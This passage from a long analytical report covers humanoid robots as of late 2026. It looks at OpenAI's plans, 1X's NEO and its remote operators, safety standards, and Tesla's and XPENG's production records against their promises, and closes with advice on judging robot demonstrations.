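None of the pilots described above took place in a data center, and OpenAI has not announced a trial of its own. The potential gain is easier to estimate than the robots' ability to deliver it. Suppose that each rack uses 125 kilowatts and takes 20 hours of labor to install and connect. To add its planned gigawatt a week, OpenAI would then need

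$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ kW}}{125 \text{ kW}} \times 20 \text{ hours} = 160{,}000 \text{ hours of labor a week}$$

That is full-time work for 4,000 people. A robot that worked 100 hours a week at half a person's speed would do 50 hours of human work, so 3,200 robots could replace all that labor if they could do every step. The real number of hours could be very different, but the calculation shows why a company with such a plan might want even slow robots. Robots would not help if OpenAI were waiting for transformers, chips or permits.

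Besides gaining labor, OpenAI would have a good place to develop the robot in its own data centers. It could standardize the racks, mark parts so that cameras could find them and change the building to suit the robot, none of which it could ask of an outside customer. Every task the robot attempted would also produce training data. However, a robot that learned only in such orderly surroundings would be poorly prepared for a family's kitchen.

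Altman's larger idea is what The Next Web calls self-replicating data centers, which he considers "within grasp". Presumably, AI in one data center would direct the robots that build the next. The robots would need to do most of the construction and probably make much of the equipment too. The humanoids with the longest work records do simpler jobs, loading metal sheets and carrying bins.

### Homes

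The best-known home humanoid on sale is NEO from 1X, one of the companies OpenAI invested in. It costs $20,000 to buy or about $500 a month to rent. It weighs just under 66 pounds (OODA Loop, *1X NEO*) and has a soft body and a four-hour battery (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it promised that the robot would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. The advertised uses were much broader and included folding laundry and tidying rooms. According to The Robot Report, if NEO had not learned a chore, the owner could schedule a remote operator, who would do it through the robot while recording training data.

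A year later, on 25 October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Computerra described NEO as already on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. NEO's hands have improved. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes tendon-driven hands that can sense touch, control their force and resist water, but argues that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. This supports Altman's view that the brain is the harder part, at least in homes.

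Accounts of deliveries differ. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, says the company has started initial consumer deployments. But in August 2026, OODA Loop reported that 1X planned to deliver NEO to its first private customers in the United States by the end of the year. Both can be true if the first homes belonged to testers. Neither account gives the number of robots.

Independent reviews of NEO so far mostly assess what 1X has promised. The computer scientist Dave Touretzky recommended two of them in a message to an AI mailing list, *first humanoid home robot* (2025). In one, a Wall Street Journal video, Joanna Stern examined NEO's limits, its safety and the use of remote operators. In the other, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee criticized 1X for selling abilities that the robot did not yet have. Both appeared before ordinary customers had lived with a NEO, so they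 cannot show how useful it is after a few months.

### Cameras and remote helpers

A remote operator has to see what the robot sees. Anyone who buys a NEO must therefore agree to let human workers look into the home, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X offers two protections: areas the robot will not enter and software that blurs people's faces.

These measures help only partly. A robot in the hallway can see into a forbidden bedroom if the door is open, and blurring faces does not hide a medicine bottle or a bank statement on the table. Blurring more of the video would increase privacy but make the robot less useful, because an operator has to see the objects involved in a chore. Keeping recordings for training prolongs the exposure. Only a robot that needs no remote help and sends no video would solve the problem completely, and the recordings are supposed to make such a robot possible.

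Customers may accept the privacy trade-off. According to The Robot Report, Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the driverless-car company Cruise and now runs a home-robot startup, compared it to Airbnb and Uber, which became popular despite privacy concerns. Vogt has a commercial interest in customers accepting home robots, and his comparison is imperfect because a robot stays in the home, unlike a short Uber ride.

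On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry asked for comments on a proposal to draw up a mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoids, Xinhua reported. The standard would require informed consent, automatic protection in private situations, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion after a set time, and permanent destruction of a robot's data when its owner scraps it. It would also restrict designs that encourage emotional dependence. If China adopts the standard, OpenAI would have to meet it to sell a personal robot there.

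### How many robots one person can help

Remote help also has to be cheap enough. If a robot needs two minutes of help in every half hour, one operator can serve at most

$$N = \frac{30 \text{ minutes}}{2 \text{ minutes}} = 15 \text{ robots}$$

This works only if the 15 requests arrive one after another, with no gaps and no overlaps. Real requests come at random. With 15 robots, each of which needs help one-fifteenth of the time, the chance that at least one other robot also needs help when a request arrives is

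$$1 - \left(\frac{14}{15}\right)^{14} \approx 0.62$$

With ten robots the chance is still 46 percent, and with five it is 24 percent. The real chances are somewhat higher because waiting robots lengthen the queue. Waiting is harmless when a robot is holding a shirt but could be dangerous when it is holding a pan of hot oil.

The cost depends heavily on how much help each robot needs. If an operator costs $20 an hour and controls the robot all the time, NEO's rent of $500 a month would pay for 25 hours of work, or about 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. If one operator could look after ten robots, the same money would cover about eight hours a day. 1X therefore needs NEO to do most chores alone, or it will have to charge extra for remote work. The Robot Report suggests that teleoperation could become a source of regular income, which would make NEO partly a cleaning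 service staffed by remote workers.

A two-minute stop at BMW's factory would lose more than one 84-second cycle, and other machines might have to wait. But people on site can pick up a dropped part or a fallen robot. In a home, a remote operator can't help a robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken its arm.

### Safety rules for robots that must balance

Cutting the power is the usual way to make an industrial machine safe, but it can make a walking humanoid fall. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* argues that existing standards were written for static, isolated machines and overlook this risk. Its author, Prather, works for ASTM, which also develops standards.

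The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing the first international safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots can have any number of legs or balance on two wheels. The standard generally would not cover a humanoid on a wide, stable base.

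In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft that had to pass a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. The standard should therefore appear around mid-2028, after the demonstration Altman expects in 2027. ISO plans a second part on how to install these robots safely for particular jobs.

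The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it leaves out homes. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control, so it might not apply to a robot that walks only by teleoperation.

Today's humanoids are fenced off partly because there are no agreed rules for robots sharing space with people. The blogger gabbyssandbox writes in *A Deep Dive Into Agility Robotics* that every warehouse humanoid works inside a cage, a fenced cell or a virtual exclusion zone, because insurers and American safety regulators effectively require compliance with standards that have no method for operating without such separation. This may not be true of every warehouse humanoid, but the reasoning is sound.

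Fenced industrial sites therefore come first because staff have training, the floor is level, and the owner can decide who enters. These reasons have little to do with the robot's intelligence. Data centers share most of these advantages because they already restrict access, so OpenAI's intended order of deployment suits both the rules and the technology. A construction site also keeps out the public, but many workers from different companies move around it, and a fence inside it would get in their way.

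Makers hope to remove the fences soon, and Agility is designing Digit 5 to work alongside people. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, well before the ISO timeline ends, and warns that the standards are not ready. Koetsier also quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data, who thinks humanoid makers are about ten years behind driverless-car companies in their systems for learning from rare failures. iMerit sells help with this problem, but the comparison is useful because driverless cars also had to handle unpredictable people.

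Home robots fall under a different standard, ISO 13482, which covers service robots for personal and commercial use. Its revision was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticized the revision because it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. A maker following the revision would still have to decide for itself how hard a robot may bump into a child.

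1X has reduced the danger from falls by making NEO light. A 30-kilogram robot with its center of mass at 0.8 meters releases about 235 joules when it falls, less than half as much as the 60-kilogram humanoid in the previous section. But the people nearby may have no safety training, and some may be toddlers.

China wants at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including ones for testing and safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). China's December proposals include mandatory standards for mechanical and electrical safety. The ministry is still consulting on whether to start the proposed projects, so companies that put humanoids in homes over the next year or two will largely have to set their own limits.

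## Tesla, XPENG and other makers: what was promised and what followed

Tesla announced a humanoid in August 2021, and five years later it had not delivered one to an outside customer. Several Chinese companies that started later shipped thousands of humanoids in 2025. Nearly all of these companies gave impressive demonstrations early on, so a demonstration is a poor guide to when a robot will go on sale or how useful it will be.

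### Tesla's Optimus

Elon Musk introduced Tesla's humanoid robot project at an event where a person in a robot costume danced on stage. He expected a prototype the next year, and Tesla kept to that schedule. On 30 September 2022, an early prototype walked onstage and waved. A second machine, closer to the planned design, could not yet walk, so staff brought it out. Tesla introduced a lighter, faster version in December 2023.

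Musk's forecasts became much less reliable when he moved from prototypes to production. In July 2024 he wrote on X that Tesla would have useful robots in its own plants in 2025 and, he hoped, robots for other companies in 2026. On an earnings call six months later, he said Tesla's internal plan was to make roughly 10,000 robots in 2025 (call reproduced in Steiner, 2025, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*). He thought Tesla would probably fall short but would make several thousand, and he was confident that they would be doing useful things by the end of the year. After that he wanted production to grow tenfold each year, or at worst about fivefold. Starting from 5,000 robots, fivefold growth would reach his figure of 100 million a year in a little over six years.

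Later accounts usually treat the 10,000 as a promise, which is slightly unfair to Musk, but he also missed his more cautious forecast. No firm public count exists for 2025, though techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* considered even 5,000 unlikely. His forecast that the robots would do useful work clearly failed. In January 2026, according to MarketBeat, Musk said that Optimus was still in research and development and had performed basic factory tasks, but that Tesla was not using it in any material way. Electrek wrote, more bluntly, that Musk had admitted that none of the robots were doing useful work.

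| When Musk spoke | What he expected |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025; robots for other companies in 2026 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots in 2025, doing useful things |
| October 2025 | A production line running before the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | No significant volume until about the end of 2026 |
| April 2026 | A start of production, with no commitment on volume |
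| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 |
| December 2026 | Large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 |

The October 2025 entry comes from Longport, which noted that Tesla had originally planned mass production for that year. The latest entry comes from EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla's planned deliveries to other companies were at most two and a half years away in July 2024 and still about 14 months away in October 2026.

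Tesla nevertheless announced in January 2026 that it would stop making the Model S and Model X cars to free factory space in Fremont, California, for what Fortune (2026) called a "still largely experimental" line of humanoids. PYMNTS's *Tesla Bets Future Growth on Optimus Robots and Autonomous Vehicles* reported a long-term goal of building a million robots a year there. Ending two products is better evidence of Tesla's intent than a forecast, but it did not get the robot ready any sooner.

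Tesla's filings are more restrained about Optimus than its chief executive is. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives a yearly capacity for almost every product already in production, such as more than 550,000 for two car models in California. For Optimus, it gives only a dash and the word "Construction" for both California and Texas. According to the filing, Tesla will use the first robots to collect training data. Tesla's report still had a dash for Optimus in December, according to *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026).

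Tesla is building robots even where a dash appears. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that production rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. If Tesla built 300 a week from the start of August to early December, it made about 5,400. Musk's forecast of several thousand robots would then have come true about a year late.

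Most of these robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work in supervised areas on tasks Tesla programmed specifically. This version, V3, is not the one Tesla plans to sell. Musk said in October that Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Building that many at 300 a week would take about eight to 15 months, so much of Tesla's early production could go to its own training program.

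The reasons for the delay are relevant to Altman's claim about the brain. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk listed the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability as unsolved, and agreed with a Tesla engineer that the hand was the main design problem. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear. The engineer also worried about the reliability of Tesla's custom gears. Tesla has worked on the robot's brain and body for five years, and both still need to improve before it can sell the robot.

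Tesla's experience as a carmaker helped less than one might expect. Musk said on the second-quarter earnings call that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to make in volume (Tesla, 2026). A new electric car can use wheels, mirrors and windshields from existing suppliers, but Tesla had to develop a supply chain for Optimus or make the parts itself. On the 2025 call, he said of existing motors, actuators and sensors, "Nothing worked for a humanoid robot at any price." That may be an exaggeration, since other makers sell humanoids.

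### XPENG's IRON

The Chinese carmaker XPENG first showed its IRON humanoid in November 2024. The version that made IRON famous appeared at the company's annual technology event on 5 November 2025. It crossed the stage with such a smooth, swaying walk that many people online thought there was a person inside. XPENG's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, responded with a continuous video showing the machinery under the robot's covering, and staff cut open the covering on one leg in front of an audience.

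This proved that IRON was a machine, but it did not show how much of the walk the company had rehearsed or whether the robot could do anything useful. It also could not rule out remote control, because the inside of the leg would look the same whether or not someone was operating the robot from elsewhere.

He Xiaopeng planned to begin volume production by the end of 2026. In June 2026 he took personal control of the robot business, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng takes direct charge as XPENG robot accelerates toward mass production* (2026). On 8 September XPENG opened a production line, and an IRON walked off it after automated final assembly. XPENG said machines carried out more than 80 percent of the main manufacturing processes, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

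On 25 November He Xiaopeng moved the start of volume production to January 2027. IRON will work as an "intern" in XPENG's Chinese stores in the first quarter, with an official launch in the second (Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026)). The delay of a few weeks is much shorter than Tesla's, but XPENG promised only a start date, which is easier to meet than a production quantity.

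*XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) gives the only production rate, stating that the line can finish one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. At that rate, one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year would yield 48,000 robots. Tesla's eventual target of 20,000 a week would require one every 30 seconds, day and night. Both are design figures, and neither line has yet run near full speed.

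Faisal's headline could mislead readers about the robot's job, since XPENG will build IRON in a factory but will first use it in showrooms. IRON is 170 centimeters tall, weighs 62 kilograms and has 76 degrees of freedom, 42 of them in its hands. But He Xiaopeng says that the hands' abilities are at an early stage, that the robot cannot work in the rain and that it "certainly won't be a perfect employee". In September the planned tasks included inspections and handling small items. In November he listed shopping guide and tour guide, followed by training, livestreaming and hosting. He may have left some tasks out, but every job on the November list depends much more on talking than on using hands.

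A showroom is still a fair test in that members of the public can walk in and ask the robot for something unexpected, which they can't do in Tesla's supervised factory areas. He Xiaopeng expects wider use in homes around 2029 or later, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026), and XPENG will not announce a price until the launch.

### Five other makers

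Unitree, from Hangzhou, has shipped far more humanoids than Tesla has sold. It showed its full-size H1 in August 2023 and began selling the smaller G1 in 2024 from about $16,000. Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, while the research firm Omdia estimated 4,200. Many went to laboratories and universities, which can use a robot that arrives without much ability because their work is to develop new abilities for it. Several experiments described earlier ran on a G1, with policies the researchers had trained themselves.

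Shanghai's AgiBot did almost exactly what Tesla failed to do. It was founded in February 2023, showed its first humanoid that August, and aimed to build up to 5,000 robots in 2025. It built its 5,000th robot in December 2025, and Omdia estimated its shipments that year at just over 5,100. However, the total includes small robots and ones on wheels, and much of the demand came from entertainment, reception work and data collection. AgiBot's success shows that a young company can manufacture thousands of humanoids within three years, but it is much weaker evidence that they can replace factory workers.

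UBTech has worked on walking robots for longer. In January 2018 it showed an early Walker, which had legs but no arms. It built about 1,000 of its industrial Walker S2 robots in 2025, almost eight years later, and planned capacity for 5,000 in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027.

Figure stopped operating in secret in March 2023 and showed its first humanoid walking that October. In March 2025 it announced a factory able to make up to 12,000 robots a year. Its best-documented work for a customer, a trial with BMW, used two robots. Figure has published much more about its manufacturing capacity than about how many robots it has made or what useful work they do.

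Boston Dynamics has the longest record. Its hydraulic Atlas appeared in 2013 and was a research machine for a decade. An electric Atlas replaced it in April 2024. In January 2026 the company presented a production version and announced a partnership in which Google DeepMind supplies AI models. The first robots were to go to Google DeepMind and the carmaker Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. Hyundai plans a factory for 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

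This partnership resembles OpenAI's former one with Figure, with one company making the body and the other the model. It may last longer because neither company has to build the other's part. But Google DeepMind is also acquiring hardware expertise. According to humanoid.guide, Aaron Saunders, Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer, now works there.

### The records side by side

The production figures are for 2025 unless the table gives another date. They are not fully comparable because some makers count small or wheeled robots and others count only full-size ones.

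| Maker | Announced | First demonstration | Promised volume | Units built or shipped | Body | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | August 2021 | September 2022 | About 10,000 in 2025 | Several hundred a week built in August 2026; none delivered to customers | Tesla | Tesla |
| XPENG | November 2024 (IRON) | November 2024 | Volume production by end of 2026, now January 2027 | Not yet on sale | XPENG | XPENG |
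| Unitree | August 2023 (H1) | August 2023 | Up to 20,000 in 2026 | 4,200 to 5,500 shipped | Unitree | Unitree; many buyers train their own |
| AgiBot | 2023 | August 2023 | Up to 5,000 in 2025 | About 5,100 shipped | AgiBot | AgiBot |
| UBTech | January 2018 | January 2018 | Capacity for 5,000 in 2026 | About 1,000 built | UBTech | UBTech |
| Figure | March 2023 | October 2023 | Capacity for 12,000 a year | Two in the BMW trial | Figure | Figure, after leaving OpenAI |
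| Boston Dynamics | April 2024 (electric Atlas) | April 2024 | Factory for 30,000 a year by 2028 | First units for Hyundai and Google DeepMind in 2026 | Boston Dynamics | Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | August–September 2026 | Expected in 2027 | None | None | OpenAI designs parts; assembler unknown | OpenAI |

The time from demonstration to sale seems to depend largely on the buyer. Unitree could sell to researchers within months. XPENG, which wants its robot to do a job, will have taken about two and a half years from IRON's first showing if it launches on time. Tesla, which wants a robot that can do almost any job, will have taken more than five. If OpenAI demonstrated its robot in mid-2027, customers would receive it around the end of 2029 on XPENG's schedule, or around the fall of 2032 on Tesla's. A model for researchers could go on sale much sooner.

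Those dates are probably too optimistic, because the table leaves out most of the failures. Companies that abandon a robot seldom publish a final production total, and some projects end before outsiders hear of them. Honda was among the leading humanoid makers in 2005. Its ASIMO robot, introduced in 2000, could climb stairs and run, and it entertained audiences for years, but Honda ended its development in 2018 without ever selling it as a product. K-Scale Labs, an American startup, took orders for humanoids and closed in late 2025.

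The bias also affects the sales figures. Companies with large totals have good reason to publish them, particularly if they want to list their shares or raise money, while those with small totals can talk about factory capacity instead. Even Unitree, one of the more open makers, reports a figure about 30 percent higher than Omdia's.

### How to read a demonstration

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event on 10 October 2024, Optimus robots walked among the guests, served drinks, played games and chatted. Musk presented them as a sign of what was coming but did not say on stage that people were helping to operate them. In one widely shared video, a robot told a guest that a human was assisting it that day. Bloomberg then reported that Tesla staff had controlled some of the robots' actions remotely, though the robots walked using AI.

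The event was therefore weak evidence about Tesla's AI but better evidence about the robot's hardware, because a teleoperated robot still has to keep its balance in a crowd and hold a cup without crushing it. The Information reported that investors and analysts complained afterward about how little detail Musk had given. The event would have been a respectable hardware test if he had said at the start which actions people controlled.

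Boston Dynamics was more open in January 2026, when it told reporters that an engineer steered the production Atlas by remote control during its stage debut. Two years earlier, in January 2024, Tesla had released a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's hand moving at the edge of the picture, and Musk then wrote that the robot couldn't yet do this autonomously. "Autonomous" can be vague, since software may keep a robot upright while a person decides everything it does. A company should specify who or what chose the task, planned the movements and spoke the words.

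A recorded video also conceals how many attempts it took. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ and the company films $n$ attempts, the chance of at least one good recording is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An unbroken shot, like the one He Xiaopeng released, can't combine the best parts of several attempts, but viewers can't tell from it how many complete attempts came before. A robot that fails nine times in ten has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but only a 10 percent chance in a single attempt before a live audience.

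Editing can also hide how slowly a robot works. GPT-6 Astra took four hours to put a pen in a holder, and a video at 100 times normal speed would show that in less than two and a half minutes. Researchers often print the speed in a corner of the video. If there is no label, viewers can look for a clock, pouring water or a person walking past, which will all move too fast if the video has been sped up.

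Rehearsal in a demonstration is harder to detect. Unitree's robots have broken sprinting records, according to *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027*, and have danced in front of enormous television audiences. These are achievements in balance and motor control, but running tracks and dance floors present few unexpected conditions. At XPENG's event in November 2026, IRON answered unscripted questions in Chinese and English, and the company said nobody was controlling it remotely. This tested the robot's ability to listen and speak, but not whether it could pick up an object it had never seen, which is what matters for most physical jobs.

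Musk made a stronger version of this complaint when he told investors that the impressive robots online were "pre-programmed or remote controlled" and that no humanoid could do generalized tasks. He is right that many demonstrations are scripted, but his claim is too broad. Robots running Figure's Helix and similar models are neither pre-programmed nor remote controlled, and some have handled unfamiliar objects. Musk also has an interest in belittling rivals.

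In October he promised that within a month or two Tesla would release a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. Such a video would show only what Tesla chose to film. A more convincing test would let visitors bring their own objects and choose the tasks, with independent observers counting every attempt.

Failures matter as much as successes, but few companies publish them. Boston Dynamics did in 2019, when it released a video of Atlas performing a gymnastics routine and said the robot completed it about 80 percent of the time. That figure is more informative than several extra minutes of film. Without such figures, viewers have to rely on clues, including any that rivals may offer. When UBTech posted a video of long rows of Walker robots in November 2025, Figure's Brett Adcock claimed that most of them were computer-generated. UBTech released more footage to show that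 they were real, but neither video showed how well the robots worked.

### Where OpenAI stands

OpenAI is betting that its general AI models, its best asset, will reduce its need for robot data. Tesla is betting on collecting that data instead. It plans to have large numbers of robots practice, and its vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that Optimus would also learn from Tesla's factory workers, recorded demonstrations and internet video. OpenAI's late start may matter little if general models keep improving at physical work. But if skilled handling needs millions of hours of robot data, Tesla's fleet will be a large advantage, even if its robots do no useful work for years.

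Other companies also share OpenAI's advantage in AI. Google DeepMind has its own general and robot models and a partner with more than a decade of humanoid experience. Other robot makers can pay to use a leading language model, and some of those models are very close to OpenAI's in capability.

OpenAI's funding appears to be an advantage over smaller robot makers, but not over Tesla. XPENG's robot research will cost nearly 3 billion yuan (about $420 million) in 2026, which is less than 4 percent of OpenAI's reported operating loss in a single quarter. OpenAI could match that budget if investors kept funding it. Tesla had $43.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its operations brought in $4.7 billion in cash during the previous three months. It can therefore pay for a long delay itself, while OpenAI would have to persuade investors to do so.

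OpenAI has a use for robots in its own data centers, but its rivals can use their robots in-house too. Tesla can put Optimus in its car plants, XPENG can put IRON in its stores, and Hyundai can put Atlas on its assembly lines. In-house use lets a company improve an unfinished robot without disappointing outside buyers. It also makes progress harder to judge, because a company can place hundreds of robots in its own buildings without any of them doing enough work to justify their cost, as Tesla has done.

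Manufacturing is OpenAI's clearest weakness. Nearly 10,000 hardware, software and production staff from XPENG's car business support IRON, and Tesla moved workers from three car models to Optimus. OpenAI has no such workforce and has never made a complex machine in volume. Its ambitions overlap with Figure's and Tesla's, as Mossalgue observes, but that does not make it equally ready. He Xiaopeng says the greatest future threat to carmakers will come from companies that master every part of robotics, and probably not from AI model companies. He has spent heavily on that theory, so it is natural that he believes it, but Tesla's troubles with hands and gears suggest he has a point.

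Starting late lets OpenAI hire engineers who have learned from expensive mistakes at other companies, and buy from suppliers that did not exist when Tesla began. A newcomer can catch up quickly in production, as AgiBot did in its first three years, though AgiBot had China's parts industry nearby.
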